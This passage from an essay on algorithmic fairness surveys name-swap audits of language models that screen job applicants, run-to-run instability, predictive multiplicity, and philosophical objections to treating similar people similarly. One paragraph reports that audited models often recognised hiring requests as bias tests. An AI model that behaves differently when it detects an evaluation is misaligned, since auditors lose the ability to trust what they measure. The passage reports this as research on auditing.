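Verma and Rubin wrongly inferred from one test that no other attribute was acting as a proxy for sex. They retrained the model without sex, swapped the sex on each record and found that no decision changed. But a model that never receives an applicant's sex must produce the same decision after the swap, however many proxies it uses. If women tended to have shorter employment records, the model could penalise short employment and still pass the test. Elsewhere in the paper, Verma and Rubin use length of employment as an example of a proxy for sex. A better check would be to see which attributes predict sex and how much the decisions depend on them.

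### Name swaps on job applications

Recent swap tests often examine language models that screen job applicants, using a method developed to test human employers. Gao and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which fictitious CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

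Gao and colleagues applied the method to fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. They created 24,024 pairs of profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, and each model decided whether to give each candidate a phone interview. The last column below adds up the pairs in which only one candidate got an interview.

| Model | White minus Black success rate (points) | Only White candidate succeeded | Only Black candidate succeeded | Pairs decided differently |
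| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

The group gap depends on the difference between the two counts, while the share of pairs decided differently depends on their sum. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference is 33 pairs (0.14% of the total) and the sum is 1,775 pairs (7.4%). The same kind of cancellation makes a group score smaller than a causal score.

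The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. Gemma had a statistically significant gap in favour of Black names and GPT-oss did not, but GPT-oss accepted one candidate and rejected the other in five times as many pairs as Gemma. GPT-oss was also the strictest model, accepting only 13% of candidates, or about 6,200 profiles. It rejected 2,803 of these, about 45%, when the same profile had the other name.

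Results for sex were similar. Gemini-2.5-flash had a gap of only 0.03 points between men and women, but it decided 7.8% of 48,048 pairs differently.

Gao and colleagues did not submit the same profile twice, so we cannot tell from their results how many of these differences the names caused. They set each model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word and is supposed to produce the same answer every time. However, a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

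### Separating the effect of a name from instability

In the lottery for all 200 loan applicants, a second draw could change an applicant's result even though race made no difference. A tester therefore needs to know how often decisions change when the protected attribute stays the same.

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job posting. Giving a top-five CV a name associated with another race or sex pushed it out of the top five 45.75% of the time on average, but switching to another name from the same group had a similar effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 72.76% of one model's top-five CVs out of the top five.

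*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 572 CVs from 11 occupations. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, generate text. The other two, JEV and Laya, are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of options. Each model ranked the candidates within each occupation. The researchers first ran each CV seven times without changing it, to measure how much the results varied. They then added one line to each CV that either stated the applicant's sex, ethnicity or region of origin, or gave a name that suggested it.

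| Model | Top-five candidates displaced on a rerun | Top-five candidates displaced by the added line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |

Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant average effect of sex, ethnicity or origin on scores or ranks. Running the same CVs again displaced almost 30% of GPT-6 Luna's top candidates. Adding demographic details displaced up to half, and a tester who ran each version of a CV only once could wrongly attribute all of that change to the details. For GPT-6.1 Sol, adding a demographic detail displaced fewer candidates than a rerun did.

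JEV was stable enough for the researchers to detect small average effects, of at most 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. An unstable system can therefore look fairer on average, because its instability hides small differences between groups.

Laya always gave the same answer to the same CV, but adding almost any line lowered a candidate's rank, including a line identifying the candidate as male or White. Rerunning unchanged CVs would not reveal this. Testers also need a control that changes the CV without changing the group, like Seshadri and colleagues' same-group names. Despite its consistency, Laya was barely better than chance at judging candidates. On a separate set of CVs, the probability that it scored a suitable candidate above an unsuitable one was about 52%.

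Seven runs per CV are enough to estimate a model's average instability, but not to establish whether one applicant's chances depend on her name. A tester would need almost 400 runs under each name to detect a difference between a 50% and a 60% chance four times out of five, at the 5% significance level.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that differences between groups largely disappeared while decisions about individuals became less consistent. The researchers made eight versions of each synthetic CV, with one name for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Language models from 2024 summarized each version in three sentences of facts from the CV and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job.

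Two models then acted as judges and gave each applicant in 5,000 sets of eight a score out of 10. The judges saw the original CV, the full summary or only the sentence about fit. Nghiem and colleagues counted a score of 6 or more as a pass. The eight names in each set make 28 pairs, and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which one version passes and the other fails.

| Judge | Original CV | Full summary | Sentence about fit only |
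| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 4.4% | 10.2% |

Scores based on the original CVs differed significantly between groups. When the judges saw only the sentence about fit, GPT-4o-mini's scores did not differ significantly between groups, and Gemma's differed only negligibly. An auditor who compared group averages would have preferred the second method, even though it made an applicant's result depend more on the name on the CV.

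Much of this was general instability in the model's output. Of the cases where changing the name caused an unusually large change in the sentence about fit, 72% to 88% also changed unusually often or strongly when the researchers reran the model with the same name. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using reruns to find fragile cases for human review, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race or sex.

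Some benchmarks now measure both group and individual fairness. *HALF* (2025), which tests language models in several fields, reports each group's acceptance rate and a flip rate, the share of hiring recommendations that change when the tester adds a demographic detail.

### What swap tests can miss

A swap test requires the ability to submit altered applications and see the results, but not access to the system's code. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that needs two queries per decision. It scores an applicant, sets the protected attributes and any listed proxies to the values of an advantaged group, and scores the applicant again.

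In Barach's test on census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions the tool ranked highest found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% when reviewers used group membership to choose cases. However, he defined a harmed applicant as one who would have succeeded after the same swap the tool uses, so the test mainly shows that the tool can rank its own findings. He also acknowledges that the tool misses unlisted proxies. Correcting the decisions it flagged narrowed the gap in selection rates but did not bring the rates to legal parity.

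CVs can contain many proxies for an applicant's social and cultural background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used 620 CVs without direct identifying details and kept the listed languages the same across versions of each CV. The remaining text still revealed this background, with an overall recovery rate of 0.757. Changing only the name on a CV leaves these clues in place, and they may contradict the new name.

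Vohra and Ravikiran sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. These comparisons used averages, so they do not show how many individual decisions changed. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

When the models ranked four applications that were identical except for names from different racial groups, they always ranked them equally. When they were asked afterwards what the request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a test of bias or fairness. The ties may simply reflect the identical qualifications rather than mask a preference, because the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing applications of different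 quality, only 2% of answers mentioned bias or fairness, and the researchers still found no significant group differences.

The format of a test can also create apparent discrimination. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. *Beyond the Name* reports that, in 41,717 comparisons, forcing models to choose between two CVs produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, well below the four-fifths threshold. The format and the order of the CVs caused this result, rather than genuine bias.

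Records of past decisions avoid some of these problems because they contain real applicants, and a gap between groups can reveal the effect of a proxy that a swap test leaves unchanged. But they rarely contain two applicants who match on everything relevant. The German data have 20 attributes for only 1,000 people, and even a close match may differ in something the bank knew but did not record. A swap test can create an exact match for any applicant, but that match may be someone who would never apply.

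### Equally accurate models that disagree

A system that ignores race and sex can still make arbitrary decisions. Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, so an applicant's result may depend on which model the developer happened to choose. Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found it in medical diagnosis, where some patients' results depended on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training.

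Suppose a share q of equally accurate models would accept an applicant. Two models chosen at random agree about her with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 98% if q is 0.99 but 58% if q is 0.7. The amount of disagreement depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, so there can be many models with little disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes this point about predicting reoffending and concludes that arbitrariness may be a far less severe problem than worst-case calculations suggest.

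Swap tests do not detect this kind of arbitrariness, because changing an applicant's sex can leave each model's decision the same even when the models disagree about that applicant. Group measures can also miss it, because two models can accept the same share of each group but different people within it.

Correcting a gap between groups can make models disagree more about individual applicants. Suppose a firm must hire 10 more women to equalise selection rates, and 30 women with almost identical scores are just below the cut-off. If two models from separate training runs each pick 10 of the 30 more or less at random, their selections will share only three or four women on average. About 13 of the 30 will get different answers from the two models, although both models close the gap equally well.

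Long and colleagues found that fairness constraints can increase disagreement between models, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of this research. The survey also cites work from 2024 arguing that fairness constraints don't have to increase disagreement, and that combining several models can reduce it while keeping the system fair by group measures. A combined model depends less on any single training run, but when its component models are almost evenly split on a person, another combination could still give that person a different answer. Cooper and colleagues studied repeated training runs and showed that ignoring how decisions vary between runs can lead to misleading conclusions about group fairness.

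*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) notes that equally accurate models often differ substantially in fairness, so a developer who compares them may be able to reduce a gap between groups without losing accuracy.

The same trained model can give different results on different computers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) changed only the precision of the arithmetic, keeping the model, records and cut-off the same. They used public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. Switching to a common setting that rounds numbers more coarsely changed 41 of a small language model's decisions, out of about 204,000, on one graphics processor and 39 on another. About 22 people were affected on both. None of the group fairness verdicts changed under the study's main tests.

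Compressing a larger model had a much bigger effect. When the model predicted whether people were employed, compression raised the share it selected from 45% to 54%, so at least 9% of people got a different decision. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Zhang and Chu had set the limit at 5 points, so the original model failed and the compressed one passed. When they adjusted the compressed model's cut-off so that it selected as many people as the original, it failed too.

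## Objections to treating similar people similarly as the measure of fairness

The loan example supports the claim that group measures miss something. Many researchers make the stronger claim that fairness consists in treating similar people similarly. Fleisher accepts the first claim but rejects the stronger one. He agrees that a college acts unfairly if it vets majority applicants carefully and picks minority applicants at random, and that the Lipschitz condition forbids this. He makes four objections to using similar treatment as the definition of fairness or as the only test for it.

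### Treating everyone equally badly

In a case that Fleisher calls Universal Rejection, a system advises a college to refuse every applicant. Similar applicants get similar results because everyone gets the same result, but people who could have succeeded at the college can still complain of unfairness. In another case, High Risk, a system gives similar defendants similar risk scores, and then its makers raise every score by the same large amount for no good reason. One can easily produce more cases from any system that treats similar people similarly by making everyone worse off by the same unjustified amount.

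*The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991) repeats an example from the philosopher William Frankena. A ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself treats everyone equally but still commits an injustice.

A defender of this measure can reply that these are wrongs other than unfairness. Ben-David and colleagues would say that refusing a capable applicant is a mistake, and that it becomes unfair only if a similar applicant was accepted. Fleisher answers that on one of the most influential views justice simply is fairness, and that on many accounts treatment is fair only if nobody could reasonably reject it. This is partly a dispute about what the word "fairness" means. His better point is that if the defender is right, fairness matters less, because a system can be perfectly fair and still do things that are clearly wrong.

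Another reply is to add a requirement about dissimilar people. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) divides comparative justice into two axioms, that similar cases must get similar treatment and that dissimilar cases must get different treatment. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, turns the second axiom into an "inverse Lipschitz condition", which requires two people's scores to differ by at least the distance between them.

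Universal Rejection violates this condition as long as some applicants differ. High Risk can satisfy it, because adding 0.2 to every score leaves the size of every difference unchanged. Replacing every score s with 1 − s also leaves those sizes unchanged, although the best applicant then gets the worst score. A rule that uses only the distances between people can't forbid this, because a distance doesn't show which of two people is better. To rule out such cases, a defender also needs a standard that applies to one person at a time, such as requiring a person's risk score to match their actual risk.

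### Biased judges of similarity

Some methods for building a similarity metric rely on people's judgements. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), for example, puts questions to a "human fairness arbiter", a qualified and fair-minded person who judges who is similar to whom. Fleisher objects that decades of psychological research have found systematic biases that people don't know they have. Combining many judges' answers, which researchers hope will reduce errors, removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge.

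Suppose the correct distance between a Black applicant and a white applicant is 0.05, but a prejudice the judges share raises their average answer to 0.15. If individual answers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 answers has a standard error of only 0.02, so the panel will settle on a figure close to 0.15. The Lipschitz condition will then allow about three times as much difference in treatment as it should.

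Fleisher acknowledges that ethics always relies on judgements. Philosophers test their intuitions about cases against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure, a method called reflective equilibrium. The designers of a metric could do the same. Fleisher also recommends using group measures alongside the metric. An extra distance of 0.1 is hard to notice in one pair of applicants, but if a system disadvantages one group by the full amount this allows, the gap in selection rates grows by ten percentage points.

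The objection applies to one way of building a metric, and it is much weaker where the relevant attribute is as simple as savings. But unbiased judges could also disagree about who is similar. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an "essentially contested construct", which means that people can reasonably understand it in different ways.

### Whether "treat likes alike" is an empty rule

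Fleisher also objects that nobody can build the metric without first deciding what is fair. He compares two universities that use software to pick students who will succeed.

- In Discriminatory Admissions, the software learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its predictions are accurate, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back.
- In Affirmative Action, the university has been adding points to Black applicants' SAT scores, to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. The software learns to admit more Black applicants.

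Each university can satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a metric that takes race into account. At the university with affirmative action, a white applicant with a score of 1400 might count as close to a Black applicant with 1250. Fleisher thinks this use of race is fair, or at least much less unfair than the other university's, but similarity doesn't explain why. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) had already remarked that defining the metric seems to require solving a fairness problem.

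Distance is also the same in both directions, so a metric designed for affirmative action could permit discrimination against the people it was meant to help. If a metric adds 150 points to Black applicants' scores, a Black applicant and a white applicant who both scored 1400 are 150 points apart. Under the Lipschitz condition, the university could then favour either of them by that much.

Lawyers had a version of this argument long before machine learning. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), Peter Westen argued that "treat likes alike" has no content until we add an outside standard for deciding who is alike, and that once we have the standard, we no longer need the principle. Suppose a bank should lend to anyone with at least $20,000 in savings. If two applicants each have $25,000, the bank should lend to both, but this follows from applying the rule to each separately. Westen concluded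 that we should give up the rhetoric of equality. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, agrees that without a criterion of likeness the principle is a largely useless tautology.

Räz (2023) proves a mathematical counterpart in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. Suppose each applicant's record includes something unique, such as a fingerprint, and the metric puts any two people with different records at distance 1. Since two people's chances can't differ by more than 1, every procedure satisfies the Lipschitz condition. If the metric instead puts everyone at distance 0, only procedures that treat everybody identically satisfy it.

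One reply to Westen is that the maxim is useful even though it is insufficient. It doesn't establish that a bank should consider savings, but it does require the bank to justify treating two people differently, and it forbids counting savings for one applicant and ignoring them for the next. Westen could correctly respond that a rule such as "chances should depend only on savings" already forbids this without mentioning equality. But banks and software often have no explicit rule. An auditor can still learn something about how a bank decides by finding two applicants with the same savings but different chances.

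Waldron accepts much of Westen's analysis but denies that equality matters only after we have chosen our principles. He describes a police department that sets the same minimum height for all recruits, a standard that more women than men fail to meet. Critics can object that whoever chose the standard did not give equal weight to women's abilities and interests. For Waldron, the idea that people have equal worth is often a reason to accept one principle and reject another. This is an effective reply to Westen, but it doesn't defend the Lipschitz condition as a definition of fairness, because equal worth is a moral idea that we can't derive from a metric.

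Fleisher finds a more practical defence promising. Once people have made their moral judgements, they can combine them in a metric and use the Lipschitz condition to find cases that violate those judgements. This is useful because a large pool of applicants contains far too many pairs for anyone to judge one by one. On this view, similar treatment is a way of applying a conception of fairness consistently, but the conception has to come from elsewhere.

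### Sharp cut-offs

Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, make nearly the opposite complaint to Westen's. They formalise the maxim and derive from it both Aristotle's rule of proportion and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity. They conclude that the maxim has content, but that it decides far more cases than we would want, and in ways most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable. In a harsher, unpublished version, Johnson (2018) said the maxim is always "either unhelpful or pernicious".

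A minimum driving age shows how strict it is to require that the difference in how two people are treated be no greater than the distance between them. Suppose only age matters, every day of age counts equally, and a 12-year-old and a 20-year-old are at the maximum distance of 1. Those ages are 2,922 days apart, so two people born a day apart are at a distance of about 0.0003. If the law grants licences from the sixteenth birthday, someone who turns 16 today can have one and someone who turns 16 tomorrow cannot. Their treatment differs by 1, which is about 3,000 times the limit.

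Without a lottery, the state could satisfy the condition only by giving everyone the same answer, so if it refused one 12-year-old, it would have to refuse everyone.

Comparing whole lives makes the driving age a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Everyone has to wait until 16, so someone born a day later gets her licence only a day later. This is a better defence than writing the age limit into the metric.

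The defence fails where people get only one decision. Berg's *Bright Lines in Juvenile Justice* discusses three cases in which the US Supreme Court restricted the punishments juveniles may receive. The Court used age as an imperfect proxy for culpability, which guarantees that some juveniles get less punishment than they deserve. Two people who commit the same crime, one just before and one just after reaching the age limit, can face very different sentences, and no later decision evens this out.

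There are still good reasons for such limits. They let people know in advance where they stand and leave officials less room to act on their prejudices. A lottery that made severe sentences gradually more likely with each day of age would treat similar offenders more similarly, but few people would think it fairer. So either fairness does not always require similar treatment, or other considerations can outweigh it.

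A weaker version of the maxim applies only to people who are exactly alike in the relevant respects. This version permits any cut-off, since people on opposite sides are not exactly alike. Fleisher reports that Johnson and Jordan think plausible versions without a metric are too weak to do much for justice.

### Values that do not share a scale

Fleisher's remaining objection is that for some decisions no accurate metric can exist. Suppose two candidates, Bridget and Claire, have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee values both community and intellectual achievement and can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, and the committee still can't decide.

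If the candidates had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should have decided between them. Fleisher thinks the committee can reasonably remain undecided, and infers that its values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. He then supposes that a metric gives each candidate's distance from an ideal student.

1. The committee can't choose between Bridget and the original Claire, so they are equally far from the ideal.
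2. It can't choose between Bridget and the improved Claire, so they are equally far from it too.
3. The improved Claire is clearly better than the original Claire, so she must be closer.

No three numbers can satisfy all of these statements.

The argument assumes that whenever the committee can't choose, the distances must be exactly equal. A defender could instead admit that the distances are imprecise. Suppose reasonable ways of weighing charity work against science prizes put Bridget and Claire anywhere between 0.05 and 0.3 apart. An auditor could then object only if their chances differed by more than 0.3. This test is weaker but still catches large differences in treatment.

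Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking of how similar people are. He notes that a ranking would show only the order of the differences, not their size, and that it would have to count Bridget and both versions of Claire as tied. He denies that group measures have the same problem, because comparing error rates requires knowing who belongs to which group but not how similar two people are. This is true of the standard measures, but a test that compares men and women with similar qualifications has the same problem once its designers have to decide which qualifications balance each other out.

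### Gerrymandering a score

Even with a perfect metric, somebody could adjust a set of scores to hurt one group and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Räz proves this for systems that give each person a number. He starts with scores that satisfy the condition and changes them without moving any two people's scores further apart, so the new scores satisfy it too.

One method is to flatten part of the scale. In the table below, everyone with an original score between 0.4 and 0.5 gets 0.4, and everyone above that range loses 0.1 so that their distance from the people below does not grow. Another method is to fold the scale, which reverses the order of people in that range. A score s between 0.4 and 0.5 becomes 0.8 − s, and everyone above the range loses 0.2.

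| Applicant | Original score | After flattening | After folding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purple 1 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Purple 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Purple 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Purple 4 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Purple 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Green 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Green 2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Green 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Green 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Green 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
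| Purple average | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Green average | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Both groups began with the same average, and both changes lower the purple average more, because only purple applicants had scores between 0.4 and 0.5. If the bank lends to everyone who scores above 0.45, flattening makes Purple 3 and Purple 4 lose their loans, while no green applicant loses one. If the bank instead lends to the six highest scorers, flattening does not change who gets a loan, but folding moves the loans from Purple 3 and Purple 4 to Green 3 and Green 4, who originally scored at least 0.12 lower.

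The trick works only if the groups have different distributions of scores. In the loan example, scores depend only on savings and both groups have the same savings, so any such change would hurt both groups equally. Somebody who wants to harm purple applicants must also be willing to lower some green scores. Folding is unlikely to happen by accident, but Räz points out that flattening could, for instance when a designer sorts scores into a few risk categories.

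Räz recommends requiring scores to preserve structure besides distance, such as the order of applicants. This would rule out folding but not flattening, which never puts a worse applicant ahead of a better one. Eva's inverse condition would rule out both if the original differences matched the distances exactly, since both methods move some people closer together. Räz also recommends combining individual measures with group measures. A check on average scores would catch both changes in the table. Finally, he suggests paying attention to how much information the records contain, and using a weaker condition than a metric where values are incommensurable.

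An earlier version of the paper, Räz (2022), went further and proposed "Leibniz fairness", in which someone decides, all things considered, what chance each individual should have of each result. This leaves nothing to manipulate, but it offers no guidance about the next applicant. Räz intended it as an ideal for practical measures to approximate, and the published paper omits it.

### Base rate tracking

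Eva argues that nobody has a principled way to choose the metric of similarity, an objection that applies even if the Lipschitz condition is only one requirement of fairness among several. Suppose an algorithm predicts who will like the next James Bond film. The obvious way to decide which people are similar is to compare the traits that predict liking the film, but finding those traits requires another predictive algorithm. If that second algorithm must also satisfy the Lipschitz condition, it needs its own metric, and so on without end. If it doesn't have to satisfy any standard of fairness, we would be judging the first algorithm's fairness with an algorithm that hasn't been checked for fairness itself.

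Equally accurate algorithms can also rely on different traits and so produce different similarity metrics. Dwork and colleagues suggested that people might have a say in how the system compares them with others. Eva replies that an optimistic member of an ethnic minority might choose a metric that ignores racial bias, and that it would be strange if her choice made a biased algorithm fair.

The regress starts only if the similarity metric is supposed to come from prediction. A regulator can stop it by making a moral decision, such as declaring that only savings count. Eva, following Fleisher, replies that the Lipschitz condition, which requires similar people to be treated similarly, does not help the regulator make that decision.

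He prefers a group measure called base rate tracking, which he proposed in 2022. It requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 40% of men and 30% of women default, the men's average risk score must be 0.10 higher than the women's. The part of this rule that forbids a larger gap has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, but it compares groups instead of individuals and uses base rates instead of a metric. Anyone with the outcome data can calculate a group's base rate, but a single person doesn't have one.

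But group averages can hide unequal treatment of similar applicants. In the earlier example, a bank gave every purple applicant a score of 0.62 for repayment and gave green applicants 0.90 or 0.50 depending on their savings. Both groups have an average score of 0.62 and a base rate of 0.62, so the bank passes a test that compares the two. It fails the same test among top savers, because 90% of them repay in each group, but the purple ones score 0.62 and the green ones 0.90. However, someone has to decide that savings matter before making that comparison.

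*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) connects this to the reference class problem. Each person belongs to many groups with different base rates, and the statistics alone don't determine which rate is right for her. The paper argues that base rate tracking either takes an answer for granted or concerns only fairness between groups, which matters less.

Eva admits that his measure, base rate tracking, misses a case in which an algorithm swaps the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group. He answers that this need not be unfair to the group, and that in realistic cases other group measures would reveal it, because many such swaps would change the error rates. The ten-applicant table shows that those measures can miss it too. Two of the five women and two of the five men deserved the job, and the employer accepted three of each. The employer therefore passes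 base rate tracking and all the usual group measures, but still rejects Female 4. Since the table is invented, Eva could be right about most real systems.

A fair procedure can also violate base rate tracking. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, describes a city that gives every house the highest score for needing lead removal, because the expense of removal is small compared with the harm of poisoning a child. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the base rates differ even though the average scores do not, yet nobody has a reasonable complaint. This case violates only the part of the rule that forbids too small a gap between average scores. Fleisher also cites a case from Grant in which the gap is too large because an algorithm overestimates the risk that Black borrowers will default, but only for borrowers so safe that they all get loans anyway.

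Fleisher concludes that satisfying a group fairness measure is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. He treats a violation as evidence of unfairness, which other facts about the case can outweigh, and says the same is true of individual measures.

### What remains of the argument against group measures

The argument from the loan example requires only a case in which a procedure treats two people differently because of their group, although they are alike in every relevant respect, and this is a reason to object. It does not require a definition of fairness. Universal Rejection and High Risk show that there are other reasons to object to a procedure, but they don't weaken the objection to treating similar people differently because of their group.

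Sharp cut-offs don't affect the argument either, because they are a problem for rules about people who are nearly alike, and the purple and green top savers have the same savings. The loan program still violates the weakened maxim that permits every cut-off. Incommensurable values don't affect the argument either, because nobody has to weigh one merit against another when the applicants match on all of them. Female 4 and Male 3 differ, but she has more education and the same experience, so comparing them requires no trade-off. The objection from incommensurable values does weaken complaints by people like Bridget and Claire, whose strengths are of different kinds.

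Westen's argument and Fleisher's point about prior judgements limit what the example can prove. Someone who denies that savings are relevant can deny that the purple top savers have a special claim to a loan. But the argument does not need to appeal to equality. If the bank ought to lend to people with large savings, it wronged the 21 purple top savers it turned away, and the equal selection rates did not reveal this. Biased judges are a similar limitation, but they matter little when the relevant attribute is a bank balance and much more when a complaint depends on someone's impression that two candidates were about equally good.

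Räz's result weakens the argument for replacing group measures with the Lipschitz condition on the grounds that group measures can hide unfair treatment. The Lipschitz condition can hide it too, and in his examples a comparison of group averages reveals it.

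## Whether equal group results and similar treatment conflict

If group measures and individual measures each miss some kinds of unfairness, an employer might want to satisfy both. Binns describes a case in which this seems impossible. An employer uses a model to choose candidates for interview, finds that the model favours men, and adjusts it to close the gap between men and women. One man then misses out on an interview and points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. If the employer changes the model again to satisfy him and others like him, the gap comes back.

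### When both demands can be met

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for interviews, and their qualifications fall into three grades.

| Grade | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50 | 30 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 |
| Low | 20 | 40 |

Similar treatment requires everyone in a grade to have the same chance of an interview. Call these chances h, m and l. The men's selection rate minus the women's is then

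(0.5h + 0.3m + 0.2l) − (0.3h + 0.3m + 0.4l) = 0.2(h − l).

The rates are equal only if high-grade and low-grade candidates have the same chance of an interview. The employer could meet both demands by interviewing all the middle-grade candidates and nobody else, but the merit rule forbids giving a weaker candidate a better chance than a stronger one. Under that rule, m must lie between h and l, so if h equals l, the employer must give everyone the same chance.

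With other groups, the demands may be compatible. Suppose 50 men are in the high grade, 10 in the middle and 40 in the low, while the women are divided 30, 30 and 40. An employer that interviews everyone in the top two grades interviews 60 men and 60 women, so it meets all the demands. If it has time only for high-grade candidates, it interviews 50 men and 30 women, so the group results are no longer equal.

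In general, the gap between men's and women's selection rates is a sum with one term for each grade above the lowest. Each term is the increase in a candidate's chance of selection from the grade below, multiplied by the share of men at or above that grade minus the share of women. Under the merit rule, a higher grade never lowers a candidate's chance, so no increase is negative. If a larger share of men than women reaches every grade above the lowest, the terms cannot cancel, and the rates are equal only if every candidate has the same chance. If men are ahead at some grades and women at others, the terms can cancel. With a single cut-off, the rates are equal exactly when the same share of each group reaches it.

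The Lipschitz condition also limits how much the chances of selection can vary between grades, but it does not otherwise change the answer. If a set of chances produces equal rates, the employer can move every chance the same fraction of the way towards a common value. This keeps the rates equal and shrinks the differences between chances until they are within the limit set by the metric.

### Fair affirmative action

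Dwork and colleagues consider a minority that makes up 10% of the population. Under a metric based on something like credit scores, people fall into two very tight clusters that are far apart. In a population of 1,000, their example looks like this.

| Cluster | Minority | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-scoring | 10 | 810 |
| Lower-scoring | 90 | 90 |

A lender has two loan advertisements, one with better terms, and the people it advertises to fall into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring cluster. The higher-scoring cluster contains 90% of the majority group and 10% of the minority group. If the lender shows the better offer only to that cluster, it treats similar people alike, but a much larger share of the majority sees the offer.

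Suppose every higher-scoring person has chance a of seeing the better offer and every lower-scoring person has chance b. The majority's rate is then 0.9a + 0.1b and the minority's is 0.1a + 0.9b. The difference, 0.8(a − b), is zero only if a = b, so to equalize the rates the lender must show everyone the same advertisement or draw lots with the same odds for everyone. Dwork and colleagues accept that these trivial rules are fair, but the rules do not take the lender's goal into account.

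Giving up statistical parity is also risky. A lender that wanted to avoid the minority could replace the poorer offer with a hostile message. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, without violating the Lipschitz condition.

Dwork and colleagues therefore use a two-step method that keeps parity. It also keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups.

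1. Match each minority member with a counterpart in the majority, using a lottery if necessary. The matches must cover the majority evenly and keep the total distance as small as possible, and similar minority members must have similar lotteries.
2. Choose the majority's chances under the Lipschitz condition, taking into account the lender's losses on the matched minority members as well. Then give each minority member the same chances as his or her counterpart.

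In the example, 90% of the counterparts must come from the higher-scoring cluster. All 10 higher-scoring minority members have counterparts there, and each of the 90 lower-scoring minority members has an 8/9 chance of having one there. If the lender shows the better offer only to the higher-scoring majority members, about 80 of the 90 lower-scoring minority members also see it because their counterparts do. The better offer then reaches 90% of each group.

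None of the 90 lower-scoring majority members see the better offer, although their scores are similar to those of the 80 people who do. They are in the same position as the man in Binns's example. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average violation is no larger than the average distance between minority members and their counterparts. But if the clusters are at distance 1, that limit is 0.8, which the example reaches.

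The lender could achieve parity more simply by ignoring all distances between the groups, but it could then deliberately select the wrong members of the minority, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy. The matching is meant to prevent this. Dwork and colleagues also note that relaxing the condition between groups makes sense if the metric is less reliable between groups than within them.

### What the records measure

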